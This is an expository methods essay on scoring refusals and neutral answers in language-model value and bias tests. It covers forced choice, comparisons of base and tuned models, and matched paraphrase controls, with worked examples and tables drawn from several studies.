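The forced format is still in use. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents the same four options as lettered choices and averages over both orders, which balances out position bias but leaves the model no neutral answer. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) again found that changes to the prompt had strong effects.

Current models differ greatly in how often they refuse. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 72 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates. The prompt required one of four answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 83.6% of the questions. Barmettler also had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. When they saw a brief summary in German, six of the nine voted on all 48, while Gemini refused 98% of the time.

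With the full official booklet, Gemini's refusal rate fell to 13%. Longer texts had the opposite effect on Grok 4.20, which refused 22% to 27% of the longer German versions but under 9% of the brief ones. A refusal rate measured with one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model will behave with another. In some of the studies in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the models also opted out more often in one condition than in another, so the remaining answers no longer came from comparable sets.

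For the questionnaire, Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and gave the remaining refusals the midpoint of the scale, 50 out of 100. The study measures agreement between a model and a politician by squaring the difference between their answers, so a midpoint lowers the score by only 25 of 100 points when the politician answered a plain "yes" or "no". A model that refused everything would score at least 75 with every party, while one that answered "yes" or "no" at random would average 50 with politicians who gave only plain answers. Excluding the models that refused most limits how much refusals can raise agreement scores, and the main questionnaire result, that models sit to the left of the parliament's centre, held for every fill-in value Barmettler tried.

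### When models may answer "equal" or "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues tested how neutral answers affect the match between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to compare every pair of values in both orders and under five wordings, which gave 1,200 answers per model. For revealed preferences, they had each model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Another language model had labeled which values supported each action, so every choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others. The researchers used Elo ratings to rank the values from these wins and losses.

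The forced version of each test had two options, and the expanded version added "equal" and "depends". Mahajan and colleagues compared the stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
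| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Two random rankings of 16 values would have a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. Llama's correlation of 0.2 is therefore compatible with no relationship, but its 0.7 is not.

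Whether more capable models appeared to act more consistently with their stated values also depended on which tests allowed neutral answers. Across the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, the correlation between that score and the match between stated and revealed preferences was −0.2 when both tests forced a choice, 0.58 when only the stated test allowed neutral answers, and about zero when both did. Only the 0.58 correlation was statistically significant.

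On the stated test, the models chose neutral options between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. On the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly kept choosing an action, Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral's 8B model nearly always gave neutral answers.

### What dropping the neutral answers did

Both rankings leave out neutral answers. Each of the 16 values appears in 150 of the 1,200 stated comparisons. On average, about 78 of those 150 remain at a neutrality rate of 48.2%, but only one or two remain at 99%. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with rates above 99% from the comparison, but a model just below that limit would still have each value ranked from only a few answers.

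They explain the rise to 0.7 by saying that a model with a neutral option uses it for close comparisons, so the remaining answers reflect its firmer priorities. This is plausible, because deleting answers at random would normally weaken a correlation. The rise therefore suggests that the deleted comparisons were mostly uninformative.

The filter can also distort the stated ranking, because that ranking uses each value's raw win rate and ignores which values it was compared with. Suppose a model always puts privacy above creativity but answers "depends" when privacy conflicts with anything more serious. Once the neutral answers are removed, privacy wins every remaining comparison, but only against weaker values. Truthfulness might rank below privacy because it was compared with stronger values and lost a few times.

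A lack of data is a simpler explanation for the fall to near zero when both tests allowed abstention. A model that gives neutral answers to 99% of the 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 30 choices from which to rank 16 values. Ratings based on so little evidence are mostly noise, which pulls the correlation toward zero. The low figures therefore don't show that models act against their stated values, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this condition. They recommend modeling neutral answers explicitly in future tests instead of discarding them.

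The neutrality rate also combines two answers with different meanings. "Equal" means that two values have the same weight. "Depends" allows for strong preferences that reverse between situations, and it is a reasonable reply to an abstract question about privacy and justice. A model could answer "depends" to every abstract question and still choose firmly in every dilemma without contradicting itself.

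### Four ways to score a non-answer

Testers have four main ways to treat a refusal or a neutral answer.

1. Drop it. This assumes that the missing answers would have divided in the same way as the others.
2. Split it evenly, as half a win and half a loss. This assumes indifference.
3. Report it as a third outcome. This needs no assumption, but it produces three shares instead of one score.
4. Treat it as the preference itself. On this view the model prefers not to choose, and the result for each item is whichever of the three responses was most common.

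In this invented example, a model has compared honesty and privacy with other values 100 times each.

| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Privacy | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The four rules give different rankings.

| Rule | Honesty | Privacy | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 75% | 66.7% | Honesty |
| Split evenly | 60% | 65% | Privacy |
| Third outcome | Wins 30%, loses 10% | Wins 60%, loses 30% | Privacy by wins, honesty by losses |
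| The preference itself | No priority | Takes priority | Privacy |

The reversal between the first two rules follows from a simple relation. If r is the score after dropping the neutral answers and d is the share of answers that made a choice, the score after splitting them is

s = 0.5 + d × (r − 0.5)

For honesty, that is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 60%. Splitting moves every score toward 50%, and scores with more neutral answers move further. When a test compares only two options, dropping and splitting always favour the same one. The ranking can reverse only when a tester compares scores with different neutrality rates, as in a ranking of 16 values.

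A tester who can't justify any of these rules can instead calculate the range of possible win rates by counting all the non-answers first as losses and then as wins. Honesty's win rate would lie between 30% and 90%, and privacy's between 60% and 70%. Because the ranges overlap, the counts alone don't determine which value ranks higher.

The same calculation can also support a conclusion. In Barmettler's referendum test, Mistral Large voted "yes" 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. Counting the refusals as "no" lowers the Romansh figure to about 48%, splitting them evenly gives about 69%, and counting them as "yes" gives about 90%. Even the lowest is far above 17%, so the gap between the languages remains under all three scoring rules.

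### Neutral options in tests of social bias

Tests of social bias often ask questions that the text gives no basis for answering, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. The neutral answer is then the sensible one, and some researchers use the rate of neutral answers as a measure of fairness. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) questions this practice. The researchers gave ten open models five such tests, each with and without a third option, "Prefer not to answer". They asked every question 25 times in each order of the two groups or statements, and had the models reason step by step.

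Their measure is the gap between the shares of the two options. It is 0 if the model picks them equally often and 100 if it always picks the same one. When the neutral option is available, they drop the neutral answers. The table shows some of their results for gender.

| Model and test | Neutral answers when allowed | Gap when forced | Gap with a neutral option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, StereoSet | 2.2% | 61.0 | 60.8 |
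| Llama-3.1-70B, BBQ | 92.6% | 26.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DiscrimEvalGen | 91.9% | 77.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, BBQ | 99.7% | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, RedditBias | 22.1% | 71.2 | 82.2 |

(StereoSet and RedditBias ask which of two sentences is more unusual, BBQ asks about people in a short story, and DiscrimEvalGen asks who should receive some advantage.)

The neutral option changed the gap by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test that Marcuzzi and colleagues report, including nine of the ten on BBQ. These figures don't support their conclusion that the option has only a marginal effect and rarely changes the gap by more than five points. That conclusion holds well only for StereoSet, where models seldom used the neutral option.

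Some of the drop on BBQ may come from the scoring. If all 25 answers to a prompt are neutral, the formula is undefined, so Marcuzzi and colleagues enter an even split, which counts as a gap of zero. Qwen2.5-32B chose the neutral option 99.7% of the time. Even if its few other answers were spread evenly over the prompts, about 93% of the prompts would have had none. Its gap of 0.4 is therefore based mostly on filled-in zeros, and is little evidence of how the model answers when it doesn't choose the neutral option.

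The choice of rule matters most for Llama-3.1-70B on DiscrimEvalGen. The gap was 77.4 when the model had to choose and 32.6 among the choices it made voluntarily. If the tester split the neutral answers evenly, the gap could be at most 8.1, because only 8.1% of the answers favoured either group.

Marcuzzi and colleagues have better support for their warning against using abstention as a measure of fairness. On BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the ranking of models by how often they abstained was almost unrelated to their ranking by the gap, and the two top-five lists had no model in common.

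### Where the "unknown" option appears

"Prefer not to answer" was always the last option in that study, and Mahajan and colleagues also put their neutral options last. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows that this placement can matter. Han trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B further for Korean and tested it on KoBBQ, a Korean version of BBQ in which "unknown" is the correct answer to every ambiguous question.

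For each of 1,402 ambiguous questions, Han rotated the three options so that "unknown" appeared once in each position. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% of the time when it came second or third. The overall difference is small, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved.

That is a large share of the questions the model answered at all. It gave a definite answer only 5.6% of the time, averaged over the three positions, so at most about 3% of the questions can have received one in all three. At least seven in ten of the questions that got a definite answer in any position must therefore have got "unknown" in another. A single layout gives a reasonable estimate of how often this model abstains, but a poor indication of which questions it abstains on.

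Even a small overall effect can decide whether a model passes a test with a fixed threshold. Han had set the passing threshold at 93% abstention. Across ten other arrangements of the options on the full set of 8,139 ambiguous questions, the same model's abstention rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, so it failed eight times and passed twice.

### When dropping abstentions makes a safer model look worse

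Han's training stages are a real case where the scoring rules give different results. One stage taught the model a shorter, plainer style, and the next taught it to avoid unsupported judgements about social groups. The table shows the model's answers to the ambiguous questions after each stage.

| Answer | After style training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 6,519 | 7,416 |
| Stereotyped | 1,397 | 535 |
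| Counter to the stereotype | 223 | 40 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 148 |

If the tester drops every "unknown" answer, the stereotyped share of the remaining answers rises from 86.2% before safety training to 93.0% after it, so the training seems to have made the model more biased. If the tester splits the "unknown" answers evenly, the stereotyped share falls from 57.2% to 53.1%. If the tester counts "unknown" as a third outcome, the number of stereotyped answers falls by more than half.

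The rise comes from a change in which questions the model answered. Of the 535 stereotyped answers after safety training, 517 were to questions that the model had also given a stereotyped answer before, and only 11 were to questions it had previously answered "unknown". Safety training removed most of the stereotyped answers but an even larger proportion of the others. Han concludes that a difference in the share of stereotyped answers can't show a change in preference when the training also changes which questions get an answer.

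Fewer stereotyped answers reach the user, which is the relevant result for someone deciding whether to release the model. But this doesn't show whether the underlying preference changed, or which answer the model would give if the "unknown" option were missing.

The problem also affects comparisons between answer formats. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when it had to choose from a list and the least biased when it answered freely. Han, in an account of the study, attributes this change to refusals in the free-text answers.

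### The case for forcing an answer

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) defend forced choice. They argue that training teaches models to hedge when asked for a value judgement, and that a forced choice gets around the hedging. As evidence, they cite earlier work in which models trained to appear neutral showed biased associations in forced comparisons.

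Eight models were asked which of two films they preferred, with "A" and "B" as the only permitted answers. Of the 200 films, 80 had critical acclaim but little commercial success, 80 had commercial success but little acclaim, and 40 had both. Each model made 20,000 comparisons in random order. All eight favoured the acclaimed films over the commercial ones, from 65.6% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 87.8% for GPT-5.4.

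The answers were also consistent. Preferences formed a cycle in 3.8% to 12.7% of the sets of three films, compared with 25% for coin tosses. Rankings from three ways of asking about preference ("prefer", "like" and "closer to your taste") correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models tested. But when the models had to recommend a film to a general audience, the resulting ranking correlated with the preference rankings at only about 0.3.

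Random answers can't explain these results. The models may have a hidden leaning, or they may have none and fall back on a film's reputation when they have to name a film. The two explanations predict different results when a model is free to decline, but the film study didn't include that option. Jee and Shaw describe only a regularity in the models' output and don't claim that it reflects an inner taste.

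The social-bias tests come closer to checking the argument. If forcing a choice only uncovers an existing leaning, a model's voluntary choices should lean the same way and about as strongly. On StereoSet they did, with the gap changing by less than six points in every model. On DiscrimEvalGen, the gap for Llama-3.1-70B fell by more than half, so the forced figure is a poor estimate of that model's voluntary choices. The fall doesn't disprove a hidden leaning, because part of it could reflect the filled-in zeros or a model that abstains mainly on the questions where its leaning is strongest.

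Marcuzzi and colleagues add that models sometimes claim to be choosing at random when they have to pick. Random picks would favour the same group in both orders half the time, but when Llama-3.1-70B made such claims on DiscrimEvalGen, it favoured the same group 89.8% of the time. A model's statement that it has no preference is therefore weak evidence that its choices will be even. The skew doesn't prove a preference either, since language models are generally poor at making random choices.

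### The case against

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, that side doesn't justify conclusions about its values. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country illustrates the problem, because it disappeared once the model could answer "No preference".

Defenders of forced choice can reply that the neutral answer is a trained habit too. Nearly all the invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues read contained a statement such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which reads like a stock phrase. Small changes in the setting can also remove the habit. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of the time through the plain API but never through Claude Code. Neither a forced answer nor a refusal can be assumed to be the model's real position.

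Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people will use the model, which in many practical cases settles whether to force a choice. Software that must shortlist one of two applicants can't abstain, so its developer needs the forced-choice result. Someone studying what a chatbot's users will read needs free replies, perhaps sorted by a second model, with the refusals counted. For Llama-3.1-70B on DiscrimEvalGen, the developer should report a gap of 77.4, and the person studying the chatbot should report a gap of at most 8.1, along with the 91.9% of answers that declined to choose.

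## Base models: comparing a chat model with its untuned version

Defenders of forced choice argue that chat training adds a habit of hedging. If so, a tester could try to avoid the hedging by questioning the base model, the version from before that training. The difference between the chat model's answers and the base model's should show what the training changed. The tester doesn't have to define neutrality, because the base model's answers serve as the reference point.

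### What the subtraction assumes

Suppose a tester offers X and Y in both orders. Let c₁ and c₂ be the shares of the chat model's answers that choose X when X comes first and second, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same shares for the base model. The effect of tuning is then

D = (c₁ + c₂)/2 − (b₁ + b₂)/2

D measures a change in preference only if both models get the same prompt, can handle the answer format equally well, and are equally prone to give a letter regardless of the content. Averaging over the two orders doesn't remove the last two requirements. Suppose a model follows the content in a share f of its answers and gives one fixed letter in the rest. If it picks X in a share v of the answers that follow the content, its average is

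0.5 + f × (v − 0.5)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Answers that follow the content (f) | X among those (v) | Average share for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 80% | 53% |
| Chat | 90% | 80% | 77% |

The value of v is the same in both rows. The measured preference for X rose by 24 points after tuning only because the chat model is better at using the format.

It is also hard to give both models the same prompt. *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models* (Karanikolopoulos, 2026) uses the same prompt as a rule, but drops the words "Question" and "Answer" for chat models, whose own format marks the two turns. A tester can reduce the remaining difference by writing the start of the chat model's reply, which the model then completes much as a base model would.

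The right base model may not be available either. Meta released no base version of Llama 3.3 70B, so Karanikolopoulos used Llama 3.1 70B instead. Developers of closed models rarely release a base version.

### A moral bias that appeared after chat training

The clearest claim from such a comparison is about why chat models tend to favour inaction and the answer "no". In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not. The researchers conclude that the biases "likely arise" from tuning for chatbot use. Co-author Maximilian Maier made a firmer claim to Dolan, saying that this tuning induced them.

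The result is good evidence that the two versions differ. It is weaker evidence that the base model had a balanced moral view, because a model that answered at random would also show no bias toward inaction or "no". It does count against one kind of format failure, since a base model that always gave the same word would have shown a large bias toward that word. A tester could check for random answers by seeing whether the base model's choices vary between dilemmas as people's do.

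Centaur's result shows that further training doesn't have to produce the biases, so the kind of training matters. But Centaur was trained on the choices of people, who don't share the pull toward "no", so its training could just as easily have removed an existing bias as left a balanced model unchanged. Huang also found that flipped yes/no questions can't show whether tuning changed the verdict, the word or the position that a model favours.

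### Opinions before and after tuning

Researchers have been comparing the political opinions of base and tuned models for longer. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that the survey answers of OpenAI's base models best matched those of moderates and people with low incomes, while the answers of the versions tuned on human feedback best matched those of liberals and people with high incomes. The table gives the similarity scores for two of these models, where 1 is a perfect match.

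| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model is less similar to every group, including liberals. Much of that drop reflects the model's more concentrated answers rather than politics. If a group splits 60–40, a model that splits evenly scores 0.9, while a model that puts all its probability on the majority's answer scores 0.6. The political part of the shift is how much more the score fell for very conservative people than for liberals, which was 0.058.

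Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the young, college-educated workers whose feedback OpenAI had used, but they caution that the data behind the released models isn't public. They describe AI21's tuned model as similar to its base models, and it did stay closest to moderates. But compared with the base model j1-grande, its score rose by 0.002 for liberals and fell by 0.027 for very conservative people, so it moved in the same direction as OpenAI's model, by half as much.

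These pairs don't isolate the effect of tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning. Base models are also a doubtful starting point because they spread their survey answers nearly evenly across the options, which makes them most closely match groups whose members are divided.

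A later study, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), found a change in the same direction using the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. The base models it tested had a total political bias of around zero, and instruction tuning moved them significantly to the left, though no model reached an extreme position.

The base models' scores call for the same caution as in the census study, because random answers also land at the midpoint of a political scale. In *Only a Little to the Left*, the base models scored near the centre on both questionnaires, while most of the tuned models scored differently on the two. The base models' consistency could come from steadier views or from answers that have nothing to do with the questions.

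Some researchers doubt that tuning matters much. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which studies models' views on US Supreme Court cases, cites earlier research that found a relatively small shift from tuning. The paper itself found no significant correlation between the models' leanings and those of their tuning data. But all the models it studied had already been tuned, so it couldn't measure the shift directly.

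### A base model that follows the labels

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero et al., 2024) shows how a base model can fail to take the test. In the study, models played two classic games, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time between a cooperative and a selfish action. In the study's Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 5 points each and two selfish players earn 2 each. If only one player cooperates, that player earns nothing and the selfish player earns 4.

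The prompt labelled the actions only A and B, so a model could identify the cooperative one only from the points. It also specified whether each player cared more about their own gain or the common gain. Herr and colleagues varied these two preferences, the order of the labels and the action behind each label. This gave 16 versions of each game, and they ran each version 100 times.

Another experiment compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, asking both to answer without reasoning. The base model mainly followed the order in which the prompt listed the labels, and the stated preferences had no effect on it. The tuned model followed the label order and the stated preferences about equally.

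The tuned model hadn't learned to play the games, though this result looks like progress. The Llama figures in the main experiment seem to come from the tuned version, since they show a strong response to the stated preferences. Judging by those figures, the points didn't affect the model's choices. It chose A, whichever action A stood for, when the prompt told it to value its own gain, and it chose whichever label came first when the prompt told it to value the common gain.

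As a result, it chose the cooperative action 50.1% of the time in the Stag Hunt and 50.0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any model that ignores the points will get this result, because the cooperative action is A in half of the versions and B in the other half. The base model, which followed the order, should also choose it about half the time. A tester who subtracted one rate from the other would get a D of about zero and might conclude that tuning had left the model's willingness to cooperate unchanged, even though neither rate measures that willingness.

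When the same model reasoned before answering, it cooperated 60.7% of the time in the Stag Hunt and 43.2% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These rates are a more plausible measure of how it plays, but they are hard to obtain from a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow an instruction to reason.

### Worked examples

A common remedy is to put a few solved questions before the real one so the base model can pick up the format. Karanikolopoulos tested this on five base models, using questions with known answers and two numbered options. The table shows how often each model chose the same option in both orders on WinoGrande, a set of difficult puzzles about what a sentence refers to.

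| Base model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 15.0% | 52.0% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 46.5% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.0% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

Random answers would be consistent 50% of the time, so EuroLLM's 15% without examples means it mostly gave the same number in both orders. On trivial questions, such as whether the sky is blue or red, all five models were consistent at least 95% of the time without examples. A base model can therefore pass a format check that uses easy questions and still give the same number in both orders on harder ones, which value questions more closely resemble.

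Karanikolopoulos concludes that when a model has little confidence in either option, an answer that changes with their order should count as indifference. Indifference can't fully explain why EuroLLM's answers changed with the order when it was given no examples. With five examples, its consistent answers were right only slightly more often (65.9%, up from 63.3%), but many more of its answers were consistent. As a result, the share of all questions it got right in both orders, minus the share it got wrong in both, rose from 4 points to 21. Five solved puzzles about other sentences don't supply the answers to new ones, so they must have made it easier for the model to use what it already knew.

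Examples can also change the preference being measured. If they show someone choosing honesty over loyalty, the base model may continue the pattern. Factual examples are safer if the right answer appears equally often under each label. The chat model should get the same examples, even though it doesn't need them, so that the two prompts still match.

### Whole sentences and partly tuned models

Another remedy is to remove the answer options. CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "Men don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about women. The tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The model can't favour an option because of its letter, and the base model is doing what it was trained to do, which is to assign probabilities to text.

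The measurement then has a different meaning, because it shows which sentence the model predicts is more likely to appear in text. That likelihood depends on how common the words are and how often people write the sentence, including when they quote it to criticise it. The measurement also suits chat models poorly, because they normally produce replies within a conversation. Karanikolopoulos rejects such scores for comparing base and chat models, arguing that they make sense only for base models.

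A tester can also replace the base model with one that has had some tuning. Karanikolopoulos uses the chat version of EuroLLM as a control because it was trained to follow instructions but not on human preferences between answers. If a change appears in the other chat models but not in EuroLLM, preference training is the more likely cause. The control is imperfect because EuroLLM also differs from the other models in size and training data. Liu and colleagues came closer to a clean comparison by starting from their own base models after a first round of training that taught the format. But any values the models picked up in that round become part of the baseline.

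### When tuning makes answers depend on the order

The format can fail with the chat model too. Karanikolopoulos turned stereotype tests into multiple-choice questions and found that tuned models expressed fewer stereotypes than their base versions. He attributes most of the drop to refusals and to answers that changed with the order of the options, and concludes that the underlying preferences stayed largely intact.

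If a base model follows the content in 90% of its answers and picks the stereotype in 80% of those, the formula gives an average of 77%. If tuning lowers the 90% to 40% and leaves the 80% unchanged, the average falls to 62%. The tuned model then appears less prejudiced only because more of its answers follow a position instead of the content.

However, Karanikolopoulos treats an answer that changes with the order of the options as a sign of indifference in base models but of a suppressed preference in tuned models. If it were also a sign of indifference in tuned models, tuning would have removed some of the preferences. Comparing a label's probability across the two orders could help decide between these interpretations, as with GPT-4o's repeated As.

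### Whether a base model is neutral

A base model learns from text that is not neutral. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, averaged over several datasets. In Dolma 3, a dataset for training base models, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 1.85% leaned right. The ratio of left to right was higher in the data for later tuning, with 2.27% leaning left and 0.36% leaning right in one set, and 1.88% and 0.42% in another.

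This is hard to reconcile with base models scoring around zero. The models may not have absorbed the lean, since political documents are only about 5% of the text and a model needn't adopt the average view in its training data. But if they had absorbed it, a multiple-choice test that they could barely answer would also hide it.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object to the idea of a neutral point. They avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. A person near the political centre may have no opinions, moderate opinions, or strong opinions that cancel out. They compared 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges, and found that the models' moderate overall scores came from strong positions on particular topics that offset one another. A base model's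 central score could also come from strong positions that offset one another.

A base model may also be imitating people. Research by Binz and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, found that models gain an ability to simulate people from their initial training, and that tuning them as chatbots weakens it. So the base version of Llama may have shown no bias toward "no" because the people it imitates have none. Its answers would then be an indirect measure of a human baseline.

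The training data of newer base models probably also includes chatbot replies. The models that Karanikolopoulos tested have knowledge cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2024, at least a year after ChatGPT became public, and by then users had posted many of its answers online. A base model that continues a question with an assistant's reply may therefore repeat the opinions and refusals of earlier chat models. This matters most for questions about the model itself, such as whether it would accept being shut down. Even if the base and chat versions give the same answer, that answer may come from the chat training of another company's model.

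### What a difference can establish

A difference between the two versions is good evidence that tuning changed a preference if, on the test questions themselves, both versions keep their choices about equally often when the options are reordered. If one version is much less consistent, the tester can compare only the questions on which both are consistent, but this leaves out the preferences that tuning weakened most. Even then, the difference reflects all the training between the two versions, and attributing it to one stage requires models saved in between.

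Even with such checks, the base model's answers are not a neutral baseline. Suppose a base model splits evenly between honesty and loyalty, and its chat version picks honesty 80% of the time. Tuning has moved the model toward honesty, but the even split could come from imitating some writers who would always choose honesty and others who would always choose loyalty. A prompt written in the first group's style could bring out a strong preference for honesty without any tuning.

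## Matched control prompts: comparing a change with a harmless rewording

A tester can also keep the model fixed and change one feature of the prompt, such as a patient's gender. Any such edit also changes the wording, so Yang and colleagues use the effect of a harmless rewording as the baseline.

The researchers started with 919 exam questions about diagnosis in which gender was medically irrelevant. In one version, they swapped every gendered term, such as "he" for "she". In another, they left gender unchanged and had GPT-5.2 reword a randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of the tokens. The table shows how often each edit changed the answers of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

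| Model size | Gender swapped | Sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The smaller model changed almost as many answers after a harmless rewording (second column) as after the gender swap. The gap is about seven questions, well within chance (p = 0.27). The larger model changed only half as many answers as the smaller one after the gender swap, but its gap of 1.4 points was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Someone looking only at the raw flip rates would have suspected a gender effect in the smaller model rather than the larger one.

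### Why nobody can edit gender alone

A prompt can express a patient's gender through a pronoun, a first name or a line such as "gender: male". Each of these puts different words in different places, and a model may respond to those words as well as to the gender they convey. An edit that changes the factor being studied therefore always changes the wording in a particular way too.

Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption in causal inference that every way of making a change has the same effect. It fails for language models, so "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues test the combined effect of the two parts of the edit against a control, without trying to separate them.

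### Three kinds of control

The researchers' main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the prompt's tokens as the target edit. GPT-5.2 has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. If it fails, they keep the closest attempt that changes a smaller share.

The two edits should be similar in size because larger rewordings change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a scenario about insider trading. Changing incidental names had weak to moderate effects on four models' choices, while rewriting the sentences had strong effects. A tester who compared a one-word gender swap with a thorough rewrite would greatly overestimate how many answers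 a harmless one-word change flips, and could miss a real effect of gender.

A simpler control is to put the same irrelevant sentence before every prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." However, this addition doesn't match the size of the edit under study.

The weakest control repeats the same question unchanged, which measures only the randomness of the replies. On questions where a model's answers rarely vary, almost any edit will change them more than repetition does. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 ethical dilemmas from medicine to 12 models ten times each in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, including many on which physicians disagreed.

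### A worked test

Counting changed answers wastes information. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% is a real change, but the likelier answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P is the set of answer probabilities before an edit, Q the set after it, and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

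The census study used KL divergence. With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for answers with no overlap. Swapping P and Q doesn't change JSD.

In this invented example, a model answers four yes–no questions. The first three columns of figures give the probability of "yes".

| Question | Original | Gender swapped | Reworded | JSD, gender | JSD, rewording | Difference |
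|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 0.091 | 0.014 | +0.077 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.035 | 0.010 | +0.025 |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.010 | 0.047 | −0.037 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.035 | 0.010 | +0.025 |

The test uses only the last column, whose average and standard error are both about 0.023. The gender edit therefore moved the answers further than the rewording did, but by only one standard error (p = 0.20). If the same pattern recurred over 100 questions, the average would be more than five standard errors above zero. The flip rate would still be 0% for both edits, because no probability crosses 50%.

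JSD does not measure the direction of a change. The gender swap lowered the probability of "yes" on the first two questions and raised it on the other two, but JSD is positive for all four. Even a highly significant result would show only that gender affects the answers, not which gender the model favours.

### The MedPerturb reanalysis

Yang and colleagues then applied the method to a published finding. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions more than people's. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound uncertain or colourful, with words such as "wow" and "really". The models and the human readers, 36 medical students, then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as a test.

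The reanalysis covered 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. In each model, it compared four edits with their matched paraphrases on three decisions, using five statistical measures, which gave 120 comparisons in total. Only five were significant after correction for multiple tests. All five involved the colourful style in the smaller model, so neither gender edit differed significantly from its control on any decision.

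"Five of 120" makes the evidence sound sparser than it is. The 120 tests apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, and two of those combinations showed an effect. Of the 120 tests, 72 used measures based on the final yes-or-no answers, which had little power in the researchers' simulations. With JSD and KL alone, four of 48 tests showed an effect.

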